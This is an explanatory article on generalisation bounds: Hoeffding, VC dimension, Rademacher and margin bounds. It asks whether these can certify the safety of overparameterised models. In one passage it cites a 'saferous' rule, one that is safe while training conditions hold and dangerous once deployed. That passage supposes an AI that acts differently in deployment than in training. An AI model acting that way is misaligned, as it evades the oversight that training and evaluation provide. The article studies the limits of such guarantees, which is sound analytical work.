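# Can VC-dimension and margin bounds support a safety guarantee for overparameterised models?

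## What does a generalisation bound promise, and what would a safety guarantee need?

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how often a learned classifier will be wrong on new examples, given how often it is wrong on its training examples. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid the foundations of the subject around 1971. Bounds based on the VC dimension, a capacity measure named after them, and later bounds based on the margin by which a classifier separates its training data, gave users of support vector machines (a family of classifiers that became popular in the 1990s) a mathematical reason to trust them on unseen inputs. Deep neural networks have since replaced support vector machines for most tasks. They often have more adjustable parameters than training examples, and for such networks the same theorems usually give no useful limit on the error rate. Whether such bounds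 can support a safety claim depends on what they guarantee, and the simplest bound illustrates most of this.

### Examples, errors and one assumption

Supervised learning starts from examples, each pairing an input x with a label y, the right answer. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives a weather example in which x holds a day's barometric pressure and cloud observations, and y records whether it rained. A classifier is any function from inputs to labels, so "never predict rain" counts as one.

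The theory assumes that every pair, whether in the training sample or met later by the classifier, is drawn independently from the same fixed but unknown probability distribution. This is called the i.i.d. assumption, for "independent and identically distributed". Langford calls independent draws the "only unverifiable assumption" in his framework, and every result in it depends on them. For weather records, the assumption is roughly right if the days are far apart but wrong if they are consecutive, since a wet day makes the next one more likely to be wet. When draws are dependent in this way, the sample size overstates how much information the data contain. For example, 10,000 video frames made up of ten near-copies of each of 1,000 scenes carry about as much information as 1,000 examples.

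The true error of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from the distribution. We cannot observe it because we do not know the distribution. The training error is the fraction of the n training examples that the classifier mislabels, which we can calculate. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error.

### One classifier, fixed in advance

Suppose someone writes down a classifier before seeing any data. Each example then works like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability equal to the true error, and the training error is the share of wrongs in n independent tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far such an average strays from its expected value. For any ε > 0,

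P(true error − training error > ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

Call the right-hand side δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

true error ≤ training error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.012, so a rule that errs on 3% of the sample has a true error of at most 4.2%, with 95% confidence. The formula doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so a one-line rule and a network with a billion weights get the same guarantee, provided that nobody used the sample to build or choose them. The added term grows as the sample shrinks, and halving it takes four times the data. *Some Statistical Learning Theory* (Zhu, 2019) gives values of 0.39 for ten examples, 0.12 for a hundred and 0.04 for a thousand.

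### A classifier chosen after seeing the data

Hoeffding's inequality does not cover a classifier that a learning algorithm picks to fit a sample it has already seen. Suppose there are ten days of weather records and 1,024 rules, each made by tossing a fair coin for every day. On average, one rule will match all ten days, so its training error is zero, but its true error is one half. The inequality holds for each rule taken singly, but not for a rule picked because it matches the records. *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* (Sutherland, 2025) explains that the inequality requires a classifier's errors on different examples to be independent, and they no longer are when the choice of classifier depends on every example in the sample.

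The standard repair is to demand a sample on which no available classifier looks much better than it is. Write H for the model class (or hypothesis class), the set of all functions the learning method could output, and suppose for now that H is finite. Each classifier in H has its own collection of bad samples, those on which its training error understates its true error by more than ε. Hoeffding's inequality caps the probability of each collection at e^(−2nε²). The probability of landing in at least one of several collections cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities; this fact is the union bound. With |H| classifiers the total is at most |H|e^(−2nε²). Setting that equal to δ and solving again gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every classifier in H,

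true error ≤ training error + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The statement covers all of H at once, so it holds for whichever member the algorithm picks, however it picks it. This is called uniform convergence, meaning that training error and true error are close for every function in a class at the same time. Covering the whole class loosens the bound through the term ln|H|. NYU Tandon's *PAC learning primer and error bounds* (2022) points out that this term equals, up to a constant factor, the number of bits needed to say which member the algorithm chose.

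Zhu has a nice illustration. It uses the results of 56 US presidential elections in about 3,100 counties. Treat each county as a classifier that "predicts" the winner by how it votes, and imagine searching the records and finding one that was right every time. With 95% confidence its true error is at most 0.31. A perfect record over 56 elections sounds like more than that, but a search through 3,100 candidates uses up much of its value. (The example also pretends that elections are independent draws from one distribution.)

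### When the number becomes empty

At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the gap that the bound allows grows with the class like this:

| Functions in the class | Bits to name one of them | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.012 |
| 2^10 | 10 | 0.022 |
| 2^100 | 100 | 0.060 |
| 2^1000 | 1,000 | 0.19 |
| 2^10,000 | 10,000 | 0.59 |
| 2^100,000 | 100,000 | 1.86 |

The bound in the last row is true but vacuous, meaning that it adds nothing to what we already knew, because no error rate exceeds 1. The bound of 0.59 is also vacuous if the two labels are equally common, because a coin toss then has an error rate of 0.5.

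The finite-class bound becomes vacuous even for small neural networks. Each 32-bit weight adds 32 bits to the network's description, so with 10,000 examples the allowed gap exceeds 1 once a network has a little over 900 weights. Sutherland applies the same argument to a 100-megabyte image network, which is small by current standards. The argument requires about 28 billion examples even to guarantee, with probability one half, that the trained network comes within 20 percentage points of the best network in the class. The bound is loose partly because the union bound treats two networks that differ by 0.00001 in a single weight as unrelated chances of failure, although their errors are almost the same.

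A network can perform well even when its bound is vacuous. A small gap between training and test error also doesn't show that a classifier is good, because both errors may be large. This can happen when the true pattern is strongly non-linear and the class contains only linear rules. A good classifier needs low training error as well as a small gap.

Modern networks have no difficulty with that part. A model is overparameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than training examples, usually enough to fit any labelling of them. Interpolation means fitting the training data exactly. For an interpolating classifier the training error is zero, so the gap is the whole of the true error. The finite-class argument has a sharper form for this case. A classifier with true error above ε gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no more than e^(−εn), and the union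 bound then gives

true error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a class of 2^1000 functions and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.07 instead of 0.19. But it still grows with ln|H|, and Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that classical bounds based on parameter counts become vacuous once the parameters far outnumber the examples.

Interpolating networks often predict well in practice, which the review *Deep learning* (2021) describes as benign overfitting. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that this never required a new theory. He says that the size of the function class was the wrong thing to penalise, and that older bounds that favour some functions over others in advance are informative even for very large models.

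### What the promise covers

Suppose a bound does come out small, and guarantees with probability at least 95% that the true error is at most 4.2%. These two probabilities are easy to confuse. The 4.2% refers to inputs, while the 95% refers to training samples. The error limit holds for at least 95% of the samples that might have been drawn, but the builder has only one sample and cannot tell from the theorem whether the limit holds for it.

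Raising a bound's confidence takes far less data than narrowing its gap. At n = 10,000, lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a billion raises the allowed gap from 0.012 to 0.032 for one fixed classifier, and only from 0.187 to 0.189 for the class of 2^1000 classifiers. Shrinking the gap to 0.001 with δ kept at 0.05 takes about 1.5 million examples for the fixed classifier and roughly 350 million for the class. A bound can therefore hold with very high confidence and still allow an ordinary failure rate.

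The 4.2% is also an average over one distribution, and the theorem doesn't specify which inputs the errors fall on. A diagnostic classifier that misclassifies every patient in a group making up 4% of cases, and no one else, satisfies the bound. The error is measured by one chosen loss, which here counts a missed tumour and a false alarm equally.

### What safety asks for

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, defines safety as the reduction of both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events, a definition taken from safety engineering. Risk is the expected loss when the distribution of outcomes is known. Uncertainty arises when that distribution is partly or wholly unknown. Learning theory deals with risk but assumes that this uncertainty is absent.

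A safety engineer can still use a generalisation bound. In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) proposed including it in the ordinary hazard analysis of a car or railway system. Engineers would use the bound on the classifier's error to help calculate the probability that the whole system causes a hazard, then compare that probability with a tolerable hazard rate. The value of this calculation depends on four requirements: a failure rate low enough for the stakes, validity on the inputs met in use, protection against the worst input, and a loss that measures the relevant harm.

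How low the failure rate must be is a social decision as much as a technical one. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, observes that 99.9% success counts as excellent in most of machine learning, but the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, complain that the main AI rulebooks, including the EU AI Act, demand acceptable risk without quantifying it. They want a public authority to set an acceptable failure probability and a domain of inputs, and statistical tests, using tools such as Hoeffding's inequality, to check the system against both. (Their δ is the acceptable failure probability, not the confidence parameter δ of a generalisation bound.) Civil aviation has long set acceptable failure probabilities, and they are far smaller than any figure in the table.

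The i.i.d. assumption limits what a bound can guarantee about the inputs a model meets in use. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) distinguish two problems. The training data may come from a different distribution than the one in the field, or they may come from the right distribution but contain nothing from its rare regions, where the classifier's behaviour then depends on the learning method's inductive bias. Under the i.i.d. assumption, the average-error bound still holds in the second case because rare inputs contribute little to the average, but it offers little assurance if the harm occurs on those inputs. Collecting more data is not a simple fix. Kaindl and Kramer want engineers to add edge cases to the training set whenever the bound is too weak, but they concede that this may break the match between training and test distributions that the bound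 requires.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a purely logical version of the problem. It defines "saferous" to mean safe while some condition holds and dangerous afterwards, where the condition holds throughout training and stops holding at deployment. Every safe response in the training data is also saferous, so the data fit the rules "be safe" and "be saferous" equally well. An i.i.d. bound cannot distinguish the two rules, because they have the same error on the training distribution.

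Protection against the worst input requires a bound on the maximum loss rather than the average. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) replace the average loss with the supremum of the loss over all inputs, which equals the worst average loss over all possible input distributions if the rule linking inputs to correct labels stays fixed. Good performance on one or several distributions implies nothing about that supremum. They consider controlling it a reasonable goal for deductive reasoning, where rules determine the right answer, but impossible in general when only data define the task, as in image recognition. Average error is also a poor measure of the risk to people when a model is used only a few times. If a model with a true error of 1% sees twenty patients, the chance of at least one mistake is 18%, and Varshney argues that for a handful of patients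 the maximum error matters more than the average. An adversary increases the risk by searching for inputs that cause errors, and Levy and Perl's certificate does not cover deliberate attacks.

Hoeffding's inequality works for any loss with known upper and lower limits, so one could score outcomes by the injury they cause instead of counting errors. This makes the choice of loss look like the easiest of the four requirements to meet, but Varshney points out that the scoring is open to dispute. In a loan decision, the applicant, the lender and society each want something different from the same prediction. The gap that the bound allows between measured and true average loss also scales with the range of the loss. If a minor mistake scores 1 and a fatal one scores a million, the gap of 0.012 for a single fixed classifier on 10,000 examples becomes about 12,000 in expected harm per use, equivalent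 to one death in roughly 80 uses.

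## How does VC dimension turn the capacity of a model class into an error bound?

The finite-class bound contains the term ln|H|, so it gives no finite bound when the class is infinite. Even a simple class can be infinite. For example, the rule "predict rain when the pressure is below a" gives a different classifier for every real number a. Storing a with finite precision makes the class finite, but the bound then depends on how many bits the machine uses, which is irrelevant to predicting rain. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, avoided this problem by counting the labellings that the classifiers produce on a finite sample instead of the classifiers themselves.

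### Counting labellings

Suppose the records cover n days, each with a different pressure. A prediction changes only when the threshold *a* passes one of the n readings, so the infinitely many thresholds produce only n + 1 different labellings. The growth function G(n) of a class is the largest number of different labellings that its members can give to any n inputs. With two possible labels, G(n) is at most 2^n. For thresholds it is n + 1, as Bachoc (2025) shows in detail in *Selected theoretical aspects of machine learning and deep learning*.

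A class shatters a set of points if its members can label the set in every possible way. The VC dimension of the class, written h here, is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinite if it shatters sets of every size. One shattered set of h points shows that the VC dimension is at least h, but proving that it is exactly h also requires showing that the class shatters no set of h + 1 points.

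The standard example is the class of straight lines in the plane, where each classifier labels one side of a line positive and the other side negative. Three points that do not lie on one line have eight possible labellings, and for each labelling there is a line that produces it. No set of four points has this property. If the four points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. Otherwise, one point lies inside or on the edge of the triangle formed by the other three, and no line separates it from all of them. The VC dimension is therefore three.

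The VC dimension of linear classifiers with d input measurements is d + 1. The origin and the d points one unit along each axis can be shattered, because the classifier's constant term fixes the label of the origin and the weight on each measurement then fixes the label of the point on that axis. No set of d + 2 points can be shattered, because by Radon's theorem any such set splits into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and no flat boundary can separate them.

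The VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters in this example, but not in general. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) describes a class with one parameter, α, that labels a number x by the sign of sin(αx) and has infinite VC dimension. We can produce any labelling of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on by choosing α, because a large α makes the wave oscillate fast enough to give each point the required sign. But the class cannot shatter four equally spaced points.

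The growth function has a striking property, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved. Either it equals 2^n for every n, or it eventually grows no faster than a power of n. The sharper form of this result, which Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah each published in 1972, is the Sauer-Shelah lemma. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i things from n. If the VC dimension is h, then

G(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, h),

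and for n > h the sum is at most (en/h)^h, where e ≈ 2.718. For lines in the plane and 100 points, the lemma allows at most 166,751 labellings out of about 10^30 conceivable ones.

The proof is by induction. If we remove one of the n points, each labelling of the other n − 1 extends to the removed point in one way or in both ways. The total therefore equals the number of labellings of the n − 1 points plus the number that extend both ways. If the labellings that extend both ways shatter some set of points, the whole class shatters that set together with the removed point, so these labellings can shatter at most h − 1 points. The count for (n, h) is thus at most the count for (n − 1, h) plus the count for (n − 1, h − 1). This is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle, and it gives the sum above.

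### The ghost sample

The growth function counts labellings of a finite set of points, but the true error depends on the whole distribution. Two classifiers can agree on all n training examples and have very different true errors, so G(n) cannot simply replace |H| in the union bound. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this with a second sample of n examples, now usually called a ghost sample, which exists only in the proof.

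Suppose that some classifier in the class has a training error that differs from its true error by more than ε. If n is at least 2/ε², its error rate on a fresh sample of n examples, called a ghost sample, is within ε/2 of its true error with probability at least one half. When that happens, its error rates on the training and ghost samples differ by more than ε/2. So the probability that such a classifier exists is at most twice the probability that some classifier's error rates on the two samples differ by more than ε/2.

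This second probability involves only 2n points. We can fix those points and shuffle them at random into a training half and a ghost half. Because the examples are i.i.d., every way of dividing them is equally likely. The shuffle doesn't change which points a given classifier gets wrong, only which half they are in. For that classifier, the probability that the error rates of the two halves differ by more than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−ε²n/8).

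Classifiers that label all 2n points identically also make identical mistakes, so the union bound needs only one term for each labelling, and there are at most G(2n) of them. Putting the steps together,

P(some classifier's training error is off by more than ε) ≤ 4 G(2n) e^(−ε²n/8).

When h is finite, G(2n) grows like a power of n while the exponential factor shrinks much faster, so the right-hand side goes to zero. Setting it equal to δ and using the Sauer-Shelah lemma gives a gap of √(8(h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ))/n). Vapnik's later version, which Burges quotes, drops the factor of 8. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every classifier in the class,

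true error ≤ training error + √( (h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln(δ/4)) / n ).

### How large the gap is

A linear classifier with 100 input measurements has h = 101. If it is trained on 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the term h(ln(2n/h) + 1) is about 868 and −ln(δ/4) is about 4.4. Dividing their sum by 100,000 and taking the square root gives a gap of about 0.093. A classifier with a training error of 2% then has a true error of at most 11.3%, with 95% confidence. The 1971 constants would give a gap of 0.26.

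The finite-class bound does almost as well here. With 101 parameters stored in 32 bits each, it gives a gap of 0.106, and with 64 bits each it gives 0.15. The gain from VC theory is therefore modest for linear classifiers, though the VC bound doesn't depend on the precision of the stored parameters.

At 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the gap grows with the VC dimension as follows:

| VC dimension | Largest gap allowed |
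|---|---|
| 3 | 0.020 |
| 101 | 0.093 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 |
| 37,000 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 1.30 |

The gap depends mostly on the ratio of examples to VC dimension. A gap of 0.05 requires about 4,000 examples per unit of VC dimension. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) calls a sample small when this ratio is below 20. At a ratio of 20, the gap is still about 0.48.

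Burges tried to violate the bound with what he calls a notebook classifier, which stores the labels of its first m training examples and gives every later input the same label. If the two labels are equally common and m equals the sample size n, the training error is zero and the true error is one half. The VC dimension is also n, and the bound on the true error is 1.30, so the bound holds. When a class can memorise the whole sample, zero training error alone is not evidence of a low true error.

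A tighter bound is possible when training error is low. A classifier's measured error rate fluctuates most when its true error is near one half, and the square-root bound has to cover that case. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* gives a version that scales the permitted deviation by the square root of the true error. For the linear classifier above with zero training error, this version limits the true error to about 0.035, compared with 0.093 under the square-root bound.

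Some early papers called the right-hand side of the bound the "guaranteed risk". Burges thought this was a misnomer, because the quantity is a bound on a risk, not the risk itself, and the bound holds only with a certain probability.

### Finite VC dimension and learnability

A finite VC dimension is both necessary and sufficient for a bound that holds under every distribution. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved that a class is learnable, in a sense proposed by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, exactly when its VC dimension is finite. In Valiant's model, an unknown member of the class, the target, supplies the correct labels. The class is learnable if, for any ε and δ, some method returns a classifier with true error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from a number of examples that depends only on ε and δ and is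 enough for every target and every distribution. Zhao notes that the equivalence also holds with noisy labels, if the aim is to come within ε of the error of the best classifier in the class.

An infinite VC dimension rules this out because, for every sample size n, the class shatters some set of 2n points. Let the distribution be uniform on that set, and choose the target's label for each point by tossing a coin. A learner given n examples sees at most half of the points, and their labels carry no information about the others. It therefore gets each unseen point wrong with probability one half, so its expected true error is at least 25%. This holds for every n, so no sample size is large enough.

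When h is finite, the number of examples needed still grows in proportion to it. Blumer and colleagues showed that any method that fits the sample with a member of the class succeeds with

n = max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8h/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

examples. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, proved that every method needs at least a constant times (ln(1/δ) + h)/ε in the worst case. The upper and lower limits differ, apart from constants, only by a factor of ln(1/ε) on the term with h. No cleverer algorithm can escape the dependence on h if it has to work for every distribution.

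The hard distributions behind such lower bounds put almost all the probability on one point of a shattered set of h points and spread a few multiples of ε over the rest. Only a small share of the examples will land on the rare points, so the learner needs on the order of h/ε examples to see most of them, and it can only guess the labels of those it has not seen. It needs this many examples because the points are rare, and rare cases are often the ones that matter for safety.

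### What a large VC dimension does not prove

All these bounds hold for any data distribution, so we can use them without knowing the true one. But they have to be loose enough to cover the worst case, which may never occur in practice. A large VC dimension therefore removes the guarantee but doesn't imply that learning will fail.

Burges gives the example of the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point. It can fit any labelling of distinct points, so its VC dimension is infinite and the bound gives no useful limit on its error, but it can still predict well. He makes the same point about some support vector machines, whose VC dimension is also infinite.

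Even for a class with finite VC dimension, the general bound can require far more examples than a particular problem needs. Blumer and colleagues consider the concept of a man of "medium build", defined by a range of weights and a range of heights. The target is a rectangle, and the class of such rectangles has VC dimension four. If a learner draws the tightest rectangle around the positive examples it has seen, its mistakes lie in four strips along the edges of the true rectangle. A direct argument about those strips shows that 351 examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.05, whereas the general formula gives about 5,100.

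Vapnik and Chervonenkis also found the exact condition for uniform convergence under a given distribution. It uses the base-2 logarithm of the number of labellings the class can produce on a random sample of size n, averaged over samples. Training error converges to true error across the whole class if and only if this average, divided by n, goes to zero as n grows. The class of all possible functions has infinite VC dimension, but it meets this condition if only ten inputs ever occur, because it can then produce at most 1,024 labellings and the average is at most ten bits for any n.

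Learning itself has a different condition when the distribution is fixed. Kulkarni (1989) pointed out that a class is then learnable exactly when it has finite metric entropy, which roughly means that, for any tolerance, a finite number of classifiers can approximate every classifier in the class.

These refinements are hard to calculate because they depend on the distribution. Vapnik derived a sharper bound for distributions known to belong to a restricted family, but called it nonconstructive because the theory gives no method for evaluating its capacity term. An engineer who wants a guarantee that assumes only i.i.d. sampling has to use the worst-case bound.

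### Structural risk minimisation

The bound so far needs one class, chosen before seeing the data. A small class has a small gap but may contain no good classifier, while a large class may contain one but have a vacuous bound. In Vapnik's structural risk minimisation, the analyst instead arranges the classifiers in a nested series of classes, H₁ ⊂ H₂ ⊂ H₃ ⊂ …, with VC dimensions h₁ < h₂ < h₃ < …. Training finds the classifier with the lowest training error in each class, and the analyst picks the one with the smallest sum of training error and gap.

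The analyst is now choosing among several bounds, each of which may fail, so the confidence parameter needs a correction. Give class k a weight w_k, with the weights summing to at most 1, and allow its bound to fail with probability w_k δ. By the union bound, all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and the gap for class k becomes

√( (h_k(ln(2n/h_k) + 1) + ln(4/δ) + ln(1/w_k)) / n ).

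The larger classes in the series do not affect this figure. If the linear classifier with h = 101 came from the tenth class, with a weight of 1/1,024, the gap would rise only from 0.0934 to 0.0938.

The series as a whole can have infinite VC dimension. Convex polygons do, because a polygon with its corners at any chosen subset of points on a circle excludes all the other points on the circle. Polygons with at most k sides have finite VC dimension, and Blumer and colleagues showed that a learner can learn all convex polygons if the number of examples may depend on how many sides the target has. This does not contradict the equivalence between learnability and finite VC dimension, which applies when one sample size must work for every target. The amount of data needed can't be guaranteed in advance, but after training the bound for the selected class is a definite number.

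For neural networks, Vapnik suggested defining the series by the number of hidden units, by a limit on the size of the weights, or by how strongly the inputs are smoothed beforehand. He reported results on handwritten digits from the US Postal database, with 9,709 training and 2,007 test examples. A five-layer network trained only to reduce training error got 5.1% of the test digits wrong. Methods based on structural risk minimisation reduced this to 4.1% with a form of weight limit and 3.95% with smoothing. These are measured test errors, not values of the bound, so they support using the method to choose a model but are little evidence of how tight the guarantee is.

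The guarantee holds only if the analyst fixes the series and the weights before looking at the sample. Otherwise, the analyst could see which classifier did best, build a tiny class around it, and almost eliminate the penalty.

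## Why does a large margin justify a support vector machine with unlimited capacity?

Support vector machines seem to break this rule. They choose a classifier by its margin, here the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point, which is unknown before seeing the data. Many also choose from a class with infinite VC dimension, for which the VC bound gives no limit. Their guarantee comes instead from bounds that depend on the observed margin.

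### The hyperplane with the widest margin

A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b for an input x, where w holds one weight for each input measurement and b is a constant. It predicts the label +1 or −1 according to the sign of the score. The points with a score of zero form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The distance of a point x from this hyperplane is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The geometric margin of an example is this distance, with a minus sign if the classifier gets the example wrong.

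If one hyperplane separates the training data, infinitely many usually do. A support vector machine takes the one whose smallest margin is as large as possible. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't move the hyperplane, so we can choose the scale that gives the nearest training points a score of exactly +1 or −1. Their distance from the hyperplane is then γ = 1/‖w‖, and training means solving

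minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The training points that lie exactly at distance γ are the support vectors. Deleting any other point and training again gives the same hyperplane.

Most real data are not separable. *Support Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) introduced a soft margin for such cases. It allows example i to miss the required score by ξᵢ ≥ 0, and the machine minimises ‖w‖² + λΣξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ. A smaller λ favours a wider margin with more exceptions, which are examples with ξᵢ > 0. The support vectors include these exceptions.

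A flat boundary is too simple for many problems, so users first map each input x to a longer list of features φ(x) and look for a hyperplane in that feature space. With two measurements, for example, the map φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) turns an ellipse around the origin into a flat boundary. Training and prediction need only the inner products φ(x)·φ(z), which for this map equal (x·z)². The computer can therefore find and use the hyperplane without computing the features themselves. A function that computes these inner products directly from the inputs is called a kernel.

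Kernels make the VC dimension very large. Burges showed that the kernel (x·z)^p on d measurements corresponds to C(d + p − 1, p) features and has a VC dimension one higher than that. For images of 16 by 16 pixels and p = 4, the VC dimension is about 183 million.

A support vector machine with the popular Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), has infinite VC dimension. Burges's proof places the inputs much further apart than the width σ. The kernel of a point with itself is 1, so each feature vector has length 1. The inner product of any two different feature vectors is almost zero, so they are nearly perpendicular. A hyperplane can therefore separate them under any labelling, however many points there are. Such machines still perform well, which Burges called a "striking conundrum".

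### Matching random signs

The standard modern explanation uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random noise. Toss a fair coin for each training input to get a sign sᵢ of +1 or −1. Then find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the signs, and average the agreement over all possible tosses:

Rademacher complexity = average over signs of max over f of (1/n) Σ sᵢ f(xᵢ).

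A single fixed function has a Rademacher complexity of 0 because it agrees with random signs only by chance, while a class of ±1 classifiers that can produce every labelling of the inputs has a complexity of 1. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, used a version of this measure with an extra factor of 2 to derive error bounds for many kinds of classifier.

For linear functions we can work out a limit in a few lines. Take all scores w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, on inputs of length at most R, and leave out the constant b for simplicity. (With a kernel, x stands for φ(x).) Given the signs, let v = Σ sᵢxᵢ. The best w points in the direction of v and achieves an agreement of ‖v‖/n. Expanding ‖v‖² gives the terms ‖xᵢ‖², which add up to at most nR², and cross terms sᵢsⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ, which average to zero because the coin tosses are independent. The average of ‖v‖ is therefore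 at most R√n, and

Rademacher complexity ≤ R/√n.

The number of features does not appear anywhere in this calculation.

To get an error bound, we return to the ghost sample. On average, the largest amount by which a true average loss exceeds the training average is no more than the largest difference between the ghost and training averages. Swapping a training example with its ghost counterpart flips the sign of one term in that difference without changing the distribution of the largest difference. We can therefore put random signs in front of the terms, which shows that the largest difference is on average at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. Replacing one training example changes the largest gap between the true and training averages by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality, a generalisation of Hoeffding's, ensures that this gap exceeds its average by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))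 with probability at least 1 − δ.

One obstacle remains. The Rademacher limit is for scores, but an error count jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses zero. The proof replaces the error count by a ramp that equals 1 for margins of zero or less, falls in a straight line, and reaches 0 at margin γ. The ramp is never below the error count and never above the count of examples with margin less than γ. Its slope is 1/γ, so applying it multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most 1/γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every hyperplane in the class,

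true error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + 2R/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The dimension has vanished, and (R/γ)² plays the part of capacity. Suppose a machine separates its training data with R/γ = 10, so that every training point is at least a tenth of R from the boundary. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.63 + 0.04 = 0.67, which is worse than guessing. With 100,000 examples it is 0.063 + 0.004 = 0.067. Other margins give these values:

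| R/γ | (R/γ)² | Bound at n = 1,000 | Bound at n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.067 |
| 30 | 900 | 1.94 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 6.36 | 0.64 |

The margin bound is consistent with the lower bounds of VC theory, despite an apparent contradiction raised in lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science. The hard distributions behind those lower bounds still exist, but their margins are too small for the margin bound to be useful. For example, the inputs in Burges's proof have feature vectors that are of length 1 and almost perpendicular, so the widest margin γ for n of them is about 1/√n. The term 2R/(γ√n) is then about 2, however large n is, so a Gaussian machine that merely memorises its sample gets no guarantee from the bound.

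Whether a machine gets a useful bound thus depends on the data and is hard to predict. In *On the Influence of the Kernel on the Consistency*, Steinwart noted that it was an open question which distributions lead to large margins. He instead proved that soft-margin machines with kernels such as the Gaussian are consistent for a large class of problems, provided the user sets the penalty on exceptions well. Consistency means that the true error approaches the lowest achievable error as the sample grows, but it doesn't bound the error for any particular sample.

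### A margin known only afterwards

The derivation above fixes γ before the data arrive, but a support vector machine's γ is known only after training. Lecture notes from MIT mention that a union bound solves this problem. As in structural risk minimisation, we divide δ among a list fixed in advance, here of margins that are each 1% smaller than the one before. The k-th margin gets δ/(k(k + 1)), and we can then use the largest margin on the list that does not exceed the observed one. For R/γ = 10, this raises the bound by about 0.05 at 1,000 examples and 0.005 at 100,000.

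The early textbook argument was less careful. It used Vapnik's theorem that, on data in a ball of radius R, separators with a margin of at least γ on each side have VC dimension at most (R/γ)² + 1, rounded up. It then put this number into the VC bound. For R/γ = 10, the VC dimension would be at most 101, the same as for a linear classifier with 100 measurements, and the allowed gap between training and test error at 100,000 examples would again be 0.093.

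The VC proof requires a class of functions chosen in advance, but the class "hyperplanes with margin at least γ" depends on the training data. A hyperplane has a margin only relative to a set of points, and one that is at least γ from every point in one sample may pass closer to points in another. Burges reported that the original argument was known to be flawed for this reason.

Burges also pointed out that new inputs can land inside the gap. If the classifier gives them all the same label, or if we count them all as errors, the VC dimension exceeds Vapnik's limit. The limit holds for what Burges called gap tolerant classifiers, which give no answer inside the gap or outside the ball and have those cases counted as correct. Support vector machines label every input. Win-Vector's *How sure are you that large margin implies low VC dimension?* worked through the proofs in Vapnik's 1998 textbook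 and also reported that the argument is incomplete.

John Shawe-Taylor, Peter Bartlett and colleagues repaired the argument in *Structural Risk Minimization over Data-Dependent Hierarchies* (1998). They kept the class fixed, as all linear functions of norm at most 1, and used the fat-shattering dimension to measure its capacity at different scales. MLweb's *Fat-shattering dimension* describes this measure as a generalisation of the VC dimension to real-valued scores. A class fat-shatters a set of points at scale γ if we can assign each point a reference level such that, for every labelling, some function in the class is at least γ above the level at each positive point and at least γ below it at each negative point. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest such set.

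The random-sign calculation shows that the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is at most (R/γ)² for linear functions. If the class fat-shatters m points at scale γ, then for every pattern of signs there is a function whose values, minus the reference levels and multiplied by the signs, average at least γ. The reference levels cancel when we average over all patterns, so the Rademacher complexity on these points is at least γ. It is also at most R/√m, so m ≤ (R/γ)².

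The proof of the error bound again uses a ghost sample, but it groups together functions whose scores differ by less than about γ/2 on all 2n points. Suppose a function separates the training half with margin γ and makes mistakes on the ghost half. Any other function in its group has a margin of at least about γ/2 on the training half and a smaller margin on the ghost points that the original function misclassified. The union bound then needs only one function from each group, and the fat-shattering dimension limits the number of groups. A further union bound over scales extends the result to a margin measured after training.

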